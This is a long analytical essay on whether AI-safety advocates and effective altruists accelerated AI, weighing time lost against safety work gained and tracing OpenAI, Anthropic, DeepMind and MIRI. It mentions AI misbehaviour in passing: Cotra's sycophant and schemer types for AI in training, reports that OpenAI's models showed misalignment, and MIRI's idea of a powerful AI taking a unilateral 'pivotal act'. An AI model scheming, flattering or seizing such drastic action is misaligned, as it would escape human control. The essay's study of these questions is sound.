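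The answer also depends on how much of the past one changes. A world in which Open Philanthropy never paid OpenAI still contains OpenAI, DeepMind and Yudkowsky. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, changes far more. In it, Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worried about AI. Most people learn about language models only in 2025. Progress is slower at first, then speeds up sharply, at companies with few safety habits, when researchers rediscover the scaling laws. The essay grants that DeepMind and OpenAI accelerated AI, but argues that critics forget the other effects of the companies' early interest in safety. It is fiction, as its author admits, and can't settle the matter, but it does show that a world without a safety movement might have had a later and worse boom.

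### Time lost and safety work gained

People disagree about how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of these ties (time lost) and how much more useful safety work gets done before then (safety work gained). Safety work includes research, companies' precautions and laws. Faster progress is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time for that work, so both effects can be measured on the same scale.

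The numbers in this example are invented. Without the ties, powerful AI arrives after 120 months, and people do one unit of useful safety work a month, or 120 units in all. The ties bring AI forward by *T* months but increase each month's work by a fraction *g*. The total is then

(120 − *T*) × (1 + *g*)

and the ties have made AI safer if this is more than 120.

| Months lost | Extra safety work each month | Total units | Result |
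|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 129.6 | Safer |
| 24 | 20% | 115.2 | More dangerous |
| 24 | 30% | 124.8 | Safer |
| 12 | 10% | 118.8 | More dangerous |

The second row adds another year of lost time, which reverses the verdict. The third adds a little more safety work, which reverses it again. The last row could be the same history as the first, judged by someone who thinks half of the extra safety work was useless.

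Real estimates of the time lost differ by much more than a year. Christiano's highest guess for the effect of ChatGPT was four weeks. On this invented scale, 0.8% more safety work would make up for that. Habryka's highest guess was 16 weeks, which would take about 3% more. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective put the effect of the whole AI safety community at 24 to 48 months at most, and making up for 48 months would take 67% more work every month. People talk past each other partly because some of these guesses are about one product and one is about an entire community.

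The example treats every month alike, although a month of research on nearly dangerous systems may be worth several earlier ones. It also leaves out who builds the first powerful AI and whether they would use the safety work. How much lost time and extra research matter also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, neither changes much. If it is so hard that experiments on present models don't help, as MIRI fears, almost only the lost time matters.

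### Ngo's charge of pessimization

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers did the reverse of what they had planned, advancing capabilities faster than alignment. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, though not necessarily the worst possible outcome.

Most of Ngo's evidence comes from the history of GPT-3, ChatGPT and DeepMind's language models. He also cites Anthropic's first paper, which described training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper says that capable language models finally let researchers tackle alignment directly. Ngo replies that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic had to build one first. That assistant became the predecessor of Claude.

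That is a fair criticism of the label, but it is weaker evidence about the effect. OpenAI was training InstructGPT at about the same time, so assistants of this kind were coming whether or not Anthropic called its own an alignment project.

Ngo makes one claim about consequences and another about trust, and the two need different evidence. On consequences, he says that alignment researchers advanced capabilities a great deal and alignment rather little. He doesn't claim with any confidence that this made the world worse, because that would take a kind of large-scale reasoning that he says he can't do reliably.

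He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend "can't be trusted with great power", and that a community that fails to hold them accountable can't be either. He wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened, rather than a tribunal, and to consider who is willing to have those conversations when deciding whom to work for and fund. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* had gone further in the 2024 argument about the OpenAI grant, proposing that objective third parties re-examine potentially every major decision that the people behind the grant had taken part in.

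The claim about trust is easier to defend because it doesn't require knowing what Google would have done. If a company's leaders let supporters believe it won't push the frontier and then push it, they give people a reason to distrust them, even if the result is good. But Ngo's claim still depends partly on consequences. One commenter pointed out that the people he criticises never thought speeding up AI was always wrong. They thought other benefits could outweigh it, so to show that they failed by their own standards, Ngo has to say how large the harms and benefits were. Ngo answered that he was more worried about their reasoning, which relied on guesses nobody could check.

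One of his examples, written in August 2026, was that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier, but Coxon resigned the next month over much the same concern.

### Was there a better plan?

Capabilities may have been easier to advance than alignment. Anyone can tell whether a new model writes better code, companies will pay for it, and more computing power usually helps. There is no agreed test of whether a superhuman system would be safe, and for years researchers had only weak systems to study. Careful people who split their effort evenly between the two would still have advanced capabilities further. A commenter who made this argument to Ngo concluded that the outcome is evidence of a mistake only if another feasible plan would have done better. Taylor had similarly asked him what the ratio of alignment to capabilities would have been if nobody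 had publicly tried to do alignment research.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the outcome alone, but it is a weaker defense of people who chose to work on capabilities. Amodei deliberately pushed for a larger model, rather than arriving at GPT-3 by accident while studying alignment, and he could have pushed less.

Holding back did not always achieve much, however. A researcher who urged the open-source group EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting models to reason step by step, is now unsure whether the silence made any difference, since the method became standard anyway. Such cases are also easy to overlook, because people who keep an idea to themselves leave little record. A history based only on what safety researchers published will therefore make them look more harmful as a group than they were.

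The commenter who thought capabilities were easier also argued that drawing attention to powerful AI would inevitably start a race to build it, joined both by people who heard it was possible and ignored the warning and by people who believed the warning and decided they had better build it first. Another commenter imagined that everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the field for 15 years. In that case, the commenter argued, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would still have developed AI, but more slowly, and campaigners for a pause would now have no chief executives on record as saying that AI might be catastrophic.

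That argument is a stronger defense of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who spread the idea, than of the effective altruists who later supplied money and staff. By 2017 the leading laboratories already knew that AGI might be possible, and a grant or a job application did more than draw their attention to it.

### Would a rival have done Anthropic's safety work?

Anthropic's defenders can cite more definite evidence. Even Ngo praises the early work of Olah's team on how neural networks compute their answers, and an Anthropic study of whether language models know what they know. One of his readers argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment research than whichever company would have taken its place, and that it would probably support a pause. The reader is probably right about the research, since a typical AI company would have had less reason to hire Olah's team. Anthropic's support for a pause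 looks doubtful now that it has made slowing its most advanced work conditional on what the rest of the industry does.

But those researchers would still have been around if Anthropic had never existed. Another reader suggested that if safety-minded people had refused all capabilities work, there might now be many more independent groups like Redwood Research and METR, and bigger safety teams at other companies. Ngo also objects that Amodei's work at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic is supposed to improve. Anyone who credits Amodei with Anthropic's safety research also has to hold him partly responsible for GPT-3.

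Marks, an Anthropic employee who leads some of that research, accepted some of Ngo's case. He said he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change his own work. But first he asked Ngo to account properly for the benefits. He wrote that current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that they might have turned out to be useless for tasks that can't be scored automatically, including safety research. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of them to luck.

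Some of the benefit would also have come later without people who feared AI. A company that sells a chatbot has to stop it from insulting customers, and will pay for that work whenever the problem appears. One commenter concluded that safety work with commercial value may be worse than useless, because it brings powerful AI closer without adding any time to study the harder problems. Another replied that a company will fix a visible fault long before the world agrees to halt AI development over one, so earlier fixes can still help. The objection applies most to training that makes chatbots more pleasant and least to research on hidden deception, which few customers would ask for.

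### Grading the routes

These ties could have had an influence through money, talent, ideas, legitimacy and policy. In the table, a link is "documented" if records or several witnesses establish it. An effect is "plausible" if some direct evidence supports it, and "speculative" if it depends mostly on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. None of the effects on the world as a whole is documented.

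| Route | The link itself | It made AI arrive sooner | It made AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Documented | Plausible | Speculative at OpenAI, plausible elsewhere |
| Talent | Documented | Plausible, with the best evidence | Plausible |
| Ideas | Documented | Plausible | Plausible |
| Legitimacy | Partly documented | Speculative | Plausible |
| Policy | Documented | Speculative | Plausible |

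If OpenAI could have raised its next round sooner, as Moskovitz thought, the 2017 grant sped it up by months at most. The case that funding sped up the company is stronger for Anthropic, whose founders had trouble finding investors in 2021. The safety benefit at OpenAI is a guess as long as Karnofsky's work on the board remains confidential.

Many researchers at OpenAI doubted that Amodei's plan to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, according to a passage by Hao that henryaj quotes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Amodei insisted, and other leaders supported him. This is the clearest case of someone close to effective altruism changing the pace at a leading company, but it doesn't prove that the world would otherwise have waited long for a model like GPT-3.

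The gain in safety researchers was small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum post, accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's 400 staff were on its scalable alignment team. In *PSA*, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) observed that much of the safety community does indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks and advising on policy. They didn't call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. But counting every safety job as alignment research would overstate how much of that research the movement funded.

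The essayist henryaj, who joined effective altruism in about 2013, argues that the scaling laws made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. That seems right. He also credits Christiano and Amodei with co-inventing RLHF, which overstates their part. He admits that all this might have happened anyway.

Ideas also spread informally. A Lawfare review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker describes longtermists, rationalists and believers in the Singularity as endlessly arguing with one another and shaping how people understand AI. They did shape the vocabulary people use for AI, but this description is too broad to show who made a particular company move faster.

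Progress on safety is hard to separate from general progress in AI. *Safetywashing* tested a range of safety benchmarks and found that scores on about half were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. Scores on those benchmarks will tend to rise as models become more capable, even with no special effort on safety, so such improvements shouldn't be counted as gains from safety work.

**Legitimacy.** Hoffman's argument that Open Philanthropy's endorsement helped OpenAI is reasonable, but nobody has identified an investor or employee who joined because of it. The evidence that safety researchers made their subject respectable inside companies is somewhat better. Someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalled that staff encouraged researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. Relaxing this took months of internal campaigning,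 helped by the arrival of Irving and other safety researchers, and the safety team could then publish more. This is one person's memory, and that person added that the content still had to suit the communications staff.

Muehlhauser has argued that most of the concrete progress against the worst risks came from dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. His examples, which he introduced with "arguably", were the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, the companies' safety policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He added that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people. His team funded work of this kind, so he had an interest in its success.

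The safety policies did spread. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's first policy. But the framework let DeepMind treat the existence of equally capable, poorly protected rival models as a reason to think that releasing its own would add little risk. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause. The policies led companies to test their models and publish the results, but there is little sign that the policies made any company pause for long.

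Safety institutes gave governments staff who could examine AI systems. Christiano joined the American institute and Irving the British one. Irving said that safety work inside companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He thought the benefits were larger in many cases, but he had found the arguments uncomfortable to live with day to day.

Policy work can also speed up AI. Ngo notes that some safety advocates in Washington worked on making it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. He also fears that by urging the US government to take AGI more seriously, safety advocates are repeating the mistake they made with the companies. Export controls were supposed to preserve an American lead that might leave time for caution. henryaj observed that by mid-2026 a Chinese laboratory had released an open model that was nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus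 4.8 and much cheaper. The lead might have been smaller without the controls, but American companies had not used it to slow down.

### What the histories conclude

Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) makes the strongest claim about acceleration. She argues that OpenAI's leaders defended their work by treating AGI as inevitable when it was not. In her view, the enormous cost of today's models and the race to build them "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did". She attributes this to OpenAI's billionaire backers, Altman's drive and talent for raising money, and the company's unusual ideology, which is the only one of these factors that has much to do with effective altruism.

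Ngo thinks Hao ignores the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a training run that cost $10 million in 2020 would cost $2.5 million in 2025, so many more groups could afford it. Hao is more convincing about the timing of the race than about whether large language models would ever have appeared.

Companies with little connection to the safety community caught up quickly. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. Their speed is good evidence that no company could have kept the technology to itself. It is weak evidence about when someone else would have started, because these companies were following an approach that others had already shown to be profitable.

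Mallaby, in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), writes that the aggressive scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Mallaby is probably wrong to include Christiano, who by Ngo's account opposed the strategy. According to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), a review of the book, Mallaby concludes that competition overrode the voices, systems and personal commitments meant to keep AI safe. The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing* lists attempts at governance that Mallaby says failed, including a review panel for DeepMind's health work, OpenAI's nonprofit board and the Bletchley Park summit.

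In Mallaby's account, safety-minded people helped start the race and failed to control it. His history supports the charge that they sped up AI, but it also presents competition as a stronger force than any one movement. Altman, the subject of Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* (2025), was never an effective altruist and raised most of OpenAI's money from people who weren't either.

### What could change the verdict

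Google's internal plans from 2019 to 2022 would help answer this question more than further argument about motives. If they showed that Google was close to releasing a large chatbot, the estimate of time lost because of OpenAI would shrink to months. If they showed that managers had shelved the idea, Hao's case would be much stronger. Records of what OpenAI's board changed between 2017 and 2021 would help readers judge the benefits of Karnofsky's seat.

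Evidence about alignment could matter even more, and in 2026 it has been mixed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. If they are right, the lost time did little harm. Transformer, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

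In August Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused training of its next model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold, according to the interview quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Safety advocates who went to work at AI companies had hoped for this, that a leading company would slow down when its own researchers found something wrong. But without those advocates, the models might have arrived years later.

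## Why did people who feared AI help to build it, and were effective altruists unusual?

If people who feared AI did speed up its development, they worked against their own aims, which Ngo calls pessimization. Taylor suggested several causes in her 2026 comment: people sincerely disagreed about the risks, some wanted to be important, powerful or rich, and many thought that somebody would build AI whatever they did. None of these causes is unique to effective altruism. Musk and Altman weren't effective altruists, but they founded OpenAI partly out of worry about AI, and MIRI once intended to build a powerful AI.

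### Disagreement about the risk

Amodei is the best example of someone who saw the danger differently. He told Yudkowsky in 2013 that the failure with the smiling faces was implausible, and according to Shlegeris he puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. Someone with those beliefs could push for GPT-3 without feeling that he was risking everyone's lives. He also held them years before he had a company to defend, so they are hard to dismiss as an excuse.

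Carlsmith doesn't fit this explanation, because he joined Anthropic despite grave doubts about its safety. His main concern was whether he could lower the risk by joining. Suppose a researcher expects to cut the risk by a tenth. That is a reduction of half a percentage point if the risk is 5%, but five points if it is 50%. So someone who fears AI more can have a stronger reason to work at an AI company.

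Sincere fear can also start a race. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and Anthropic each give themselves a 5% chance of building an aligned superintelligence and give their rival 2.5%. Each then wants to build it first. But they can't both be right about which of them is safer, so they would do better to compare methods. In practice, the founders of both companies had left or avoided a competitor because they didn't trust the people who ran it, so they were unlikely to share their methods.

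### Money and importance

Ngo uses his own case as evidence that people wanted status. In *What just happened?* he writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While working on the retrospective, he reread an old post about the alignment community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that the community would alienate OpenAI.

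Ngo describes such behaviour using three characters that Cotra invented for AI systems in training. A saint sincerely tries to do what is wanted, a sycophant seeks short-term approval, and a schemer hides its real aims. Ngo thinks people become sycophants by flinching away from critical thoughts about anyone powerful. He did this himself when Altman told him that faster progress would make AI safer.

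One researcher who replied to Ngo wrote that a job in capabilities would probably pay ten times as much, but that staying alive was worth more than a few million dollars. Another answered that most people can't keep turning down such rewards for long. This second researcher thought that people's beliefs drift until the rewarding job seems harmless or even helpful, and that hardly anyone decides to help kill everyone for money. Nor, in this view, does intelligence prevent the drift, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. The first researcher's choice suggests that not everyone drifts this way, though people who resist may be rare.

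Greed is a poor explanation for why Anthropic's founders built AI. They pledged 80% of their shares to charity, and in 2022 they held back a working chatbot when releasing it would have made them famous. A wish to be important is harder to rule out, because they can give away nearly all that wealth and still control the company.

Irving and Christiano both left AI companies for government jobs. Ngo gives them only some credit for this, because they moved from one kind of power to another. That seems too strict, because if joining a company and leaving it both count as seeking power, almost nothing anyone does could be evidence against that explanation.

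### "It's going to happen anyway"

The best documented reason is the belief that AI was inevitable, because people gave that reason at the time. Before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Amodei reasoned in a similar way in 2019. He told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would come, so OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties. If OpenAI handled those well, he said, it would be ready "for the bigger leagues". Hao points out, in the passage that *What just happened?* quotes, that this reasoning makes sense only if AGI is coming regardless.

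Taylor hasn't decided how correct these intuitions were. They didn't persuade everyone to join in. Early in 2023 ACS, a small alignment research group, discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving a model space to write out its thoughts and building software around it so that it could act as an agent. Both ideas seemed obvious, so the group had good reason to expect that others would find them. It published nothing about them and went back to theory. One of its researchers says that the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and that people get no credit for holding back.

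Ngo calls what the others did "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people see an outcome as so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become a major force pushing the world towards it.

An invented example shows how this can happen even when every estimate is correct. Five laboratories are working on powerful AI. Each estimates that if it closed, the other four would hire its staff and finish the work one month later, so it considers itself responsible for speeding up the work by one month. The five estimates add up to five months, but if all five laboratories closed, the work would take five years longer.

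Ngo's remedy is for people to choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves. One of his practical reasons is that other people copy what respected researchers do. He also argues on moral grounds that if two groups do something harmful together, both are responsible, even if it would still have happened had only one of them taken part. He counts Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as an example, because it turned out to be a much larger share of the donations than it had seemed.

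He compares arguments about small contributions with an investor's plan to profit from a stock market bubble. The investor knows that prices are far too high but expects them to keep rising and plans to sell before the crash. The plan depends on guessing what everyone else will do, and every investor who follows it makes the bubble bigger.

There are several objections to his account:

- Altman may not have made a mistake at all. One reader thought that he had simply seen a chance to gain power and taken it.
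- It is unclear how far the principle goes. Another reader, who admitted to having jumped down the slope too often, asked whether people should also refuse to use ChatGPT, or dismiss superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting the AI bubble. A third suggested asking a five-year-old, who would say to tell the truth, not to hide your views and not to found companies that speed up AI. That is a good rule for founders but doesn't settle the question about ChatGPT.
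- People may have had too little power to do anything else. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists six political struggles at OpenAI and counts only two as victories for safety. One of the two, which stopped the company from becoming fully for-profit, took sustained pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. If it takes half of a company's staff to win such a struggle and only 5% share the worry, the essay argues, they should recruit more people first.

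The last objection is fair to a junior researcher at OpenAI in 2022, but it doesn't excuse Altman in 2015 or Amodei in 2019, who had a large say in what their companies did.

The slippery slope also explains OpenAI and Anthropic better than DeepMind. When Legg and Hassabis started their company in 2010, few researchers took AGI seriously, and no obvious rival was about to build it. They had to believe that AGI was possible and that they should be the ones to make it. The argument that AGI was inevitable became much more convincing once DeepMind existed.

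### Is the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking"?

In July 2024, while working at OpenAI, Ngo argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community was "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. He added that this did not make its members selfish or power-hungry. A community of generous people could fit the description if they all concluded that they could help most by gaining influence over governments and AI companies.

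Ngo gave three reasons why people in AI safety tend to seek power: they judge actions by their consequences, believe that time is short, and concentrate on reaching elites. In the discussion that followed, someone asked whether going to a networking event would count as seeking power. Ngo answered that one event is not a pattern, but that someone who takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find is seeking power. He thought people in AI safety did this much more than people in other communities.

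Ngo warned that other people resist anyone who accumulates power, and that it is mostly an illusion to think clever people can avoid this. Some later events fit his warning. By 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruists by name, though they were also angry with Anthropic over its limits on military use, which may explain some of their hostility.

In the discussion, critics exposed some weaknesses in the argument. One found it strange that an OpenAI employee had written about the safety community's search for power without discussing OpenAI, which openly wanted to build the most powerful technology ever invented. Another wanted a proper comparison with similar movements, such as the one against climate change. Without that comparison, Ngo's claim that the safety community seeks power "much more than other communities" is only an impression.

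People also disagreed about whom the label covered. Critics objected to grouping MIRI and Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, with Open Philanthropy. Ngo thought they sounded like members of one Protestant church insisting that they had nothing in common with another.

Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that it matters a great deal whether you plan to use power yourself or suggest that someone else use it. If you ask the US government to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, he said, you gain hardly any power, because you won't be in charge of the government. Someone defending his view compared MIRI to a blacksmith who makes a sword for a customer who wants to overthrow the king, which may be a terrible thing to do but isn't an attempt to rule.

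A critic replied that outsiders would not find this reassuring. If communists said they didn't care who built a world-changing AI as long as it followed Marxist doctrine, most people would still think the communists were trying to take over. The reply is strong against a group that wants to decide an AI's values, but weaker against one that asks elected governments for a ban, as MIRI does now.

### Are consequences easier to bend than rules?

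Ngo thinks reasoning from consequences made this worse. There are many possible futures, so a researcher can nearly always find one in which a favourite project helps. A researcher who also wants a particular job can easily dwell on that future and forget the others. A fixed rule such as "don't advance capabilities" makes this harder.

One commenter pointed out that people can choose convenient rules too. A group may agree that integrity is essential but disagree about whether honesty means never lying or making sure that people have an accurate impression of everything important. Someone else gave the best answer, which was that once a community has settled on its rules, a member who wants to change them has to explain why. Someone who reasons from consequences can change course whenever there is new evidence, and evidence about AI changes every month, so it is hard for others to tell whether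 a change of mind is honest or just convenient.

Christiano had a personal rule of this kind. He tried to make each choice as though everyone would learn that he was the sort of person who made it. Ngo thinks the rule is reasonable between individuals but can miss a public problem. An employee who never criticises the company might be content for everyone to know that. The harm comes when people who don't know it take a respected employee's silence as a sign that the company is behaving well.

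Dai doubted that consequentialism was to blame at all. He argued that people who are very sure of their own goodness can talk themselves into wanting more power whatever moral theory they hold, and that religions and political movements have often done so.

Taylor blames utilitarianism for FTX but not for OpenAI. One plausible reason is that utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, can recommend reckless bets. Suppose a donor is offered a bet with a 51% chance of doubling a fortune and a 49% chance of losing it all. The average result is 1.02 times the original fortune, so a donor who cares only about the average would keep betting long after most people would stop. After ten rounds, the average is 1.22 times the original fortune, but the chance of having any money left is about 0.1%.

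Bankman-Fried seems to have thought of himself as a utilitarian, and he gambled with his customers' money. On the effective altruists' forum, some people argued that his fraud was a terrible bet even by utilitarian standards, since it was likely to do enormous damage. They concluded that utilitarianism might still be true as a theory of what makes actions right, but that people are too bad at the calculations to use it for daily decisions without firm rules against theft and lying. One of them had once thought that a person who secretly ignored such rules for the greater good was a hypothetical from philosophy papers. After FTX collapsed, this commenter worried about what would happen if even 15% of the effective altruists working on AI and pandemics were willing to ignore the rules in this way.

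OpenAI is different because Altman's argument does not depend on utilitarianism. A patriot who wanted America to win, or a businessman who disliked Google, could reason the same way.

Effective altruists may still have been unusual in whom they trusted. Ngo thinks they treat large donations and personal sacrifices, such as being vegan, as evidence that someone is trustworthy. He considers a willingness to criticise powerful people much better evidence, because altruism and integrity are different. Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy even though he was vegan and had promised to give away his fortune.

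### Who started the AI companies?

Yudkowsky's circle was helping an AI company before effective altruists began to fund AI work. By one account, Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, who still wanted AI to arrive as soon as possible. In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel at an event that Thiel and MIRI hosted.

Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for *The Infinity Machine*, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot". Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended. The endorsement was not the only reason for the investment. Luke Nosek, Thiel's colleague at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, did more than Thiel to make it happen. Tallinn was another early investor.

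Musk and Altman then started OpenAI partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control AGI. They planned to share their technology widely. Alexander argued on his blog at the time that if advanced AI was hard to control, openness would let the least careful group in the world determine how quickly it was developed.

The founders knew about this objection and were worried, but they carried on. Documents from Musk's lawsuit show that Hassabis raised Alexander's article with Musk. In 2016 Sutskever wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". In a conversation Brockman recorded in his journal in 2017, Musk did not want to "pave road to hell with good intentions", and Sutskever said that they should not create AGI before making it act in people's interests.

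Musk also wanted control. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he tried to take full control of OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, when it became clear that larger models would cost billions of dollars. The other leaders refused, and he left in February 2018. He later founded a competitor, xAI. Ngo used to think the founding of OpenAI showed how quickly people in Silicon Valley act on an idea, but he now thinks it showed how much they want power.

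| Company | People worried about AI who helped to start it | Tie to effective altruism at the start |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Legg, with Yudkowsky's introduction and some of Tallinn's money | None known |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Musk and Altman | Loose. Musk had spoken at an effective altruism conference that August |
| Anthropic, 2021 | The Amodeis and their colleagues | Close |
| xAI, 2023 | Musk | Loose, through Musk |

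Effective altruists therefore weren't unusual in helping to build what they feared. Alexander later wrote that everyone in the early 2010s had been trying to avoid an AI race. A reader asked who "everyone" was, since it certainly didn't include Nvidia, the big technology companies or the universities. "Everyone" was a small group, and several of its members helped to start the companies that now compete.

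Effective altruists were unusual in having a large, professional funder whose job was to compare ways of reducing the risk. Ngo thinks this funder made a mistake of its own by giving too much weight to prestige. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and doubted them for years, largely because few impressive people endorsed them. After he changed his mind, most of the money still went to prestigious institutions. MIRI's first grant was half the size of the one the Future of Life Institute had received a year earlier, and a tenth of what Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley received. In 2017, university groups received nearly $10 million, more than twice as much as MIRI.

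Prestige probably played a part, but Open Philanthropy's advisers had also read MIRI's papers and found them unimpressive. Ngo thinks MIRI had earned the money by being right about the danger so early. Dai replies that MIRI might have spent it on building an AI.

### Did MIRI plan to build a powerful AI itself?

In its early years, MIRI intended to build AI itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document about how to design a friendly AI. In a talk that appeared online in 2011, he said that his job was first to solve the design problem and then to "go and actually build one". He said the institute existed because somebody had to build it, and "'Someone' is us."

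Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then to reshape the world accordingly. He had argued in 2008 that the first mind to reach a certain level of intelligence might decide the future of all life that began on Earth. MIRI therefore had the same reason to finish first as the companies it later criticised.

Around 2016, MIRI scaled back its goal and began to think about a more limited AI that would carry out one large task to make the world safe, which it called a "pivotal act". One example was melting all the world's graphics processors so that nobody could train a dangerous AI. Taylor, who worked there at the time, once suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, but her colleagues told her the act had to be much bigger.

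It is much less clear who was supposed to build this limited AI. Dai believes MIRI still hoped to build it. He found no clear retraction of the earlier plan, and he recalls Taylor telling him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* also quotes Yudkowsky as writing in 2017 that success essentially depended on "trusting me or Nate Soares to actually work". Taylor is more cautious. She says MIRI encouraged people to think about pivotal acts, but that it was ambiguous how far MIRI was trying to perform one.

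Habryka strongly disagreed with Dai. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, and thought they were mainly trying to make technical progress, build a research field and help important people think more clearly. He said that judging the later MIRI by its earliest plans was like judging adults by their school essays. A critic replied that the comparison would be fair if MIRI had disowned the old plan, but that much of what Yudkowsky wrote afterwards was consistent with it. Another person doubted that MIRI could have had such a plan in 2016, because Yudkowsky has said, "I did my crying in 2015", apparently meaning that he had lost hope by then.

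Habryka's experience makes his account valuable, but even he knows less about the four or five years when MIRI kept most of its research confidential, and he thinks MIRI may have come closer to the old plan then. The evidence is therefore strong up to about 2013 and weak after that.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that the plan itself did little to speed up AI. He doubted that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and thought Hassabis more likely expected MIRI to fail. If Yudkowsky did speed up AI, Byrnes argued, he did so by telling people how important it would be and introducing them to investors, which he could have done without planning to build an AI.

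Byrnes also asked what MIRI should have done instead. In 2011 Dai had suggested trying to delay AI while using embryo selection or cloning to produce many more geniuses, some of whom might solve alignment. Byrnes replied that most living geniuses don't work on alignment, and that they have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so having more of them would speed up both. Yudkowsky had also considered enhancing human intelligence, and had written that he was not confident Friendly AI was easier or safer than that.

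Byrnes understood MIRI to be arguing that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. Anthropic's founders defend working at the frontier in much the same way. MIRI gave up the plan when its confidential research fell short. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with MIRI, had predicted that a small team would be able to stop if it could not show that its design was safe. MIRI could also stop more easily because it had no product, customers or shareholders.
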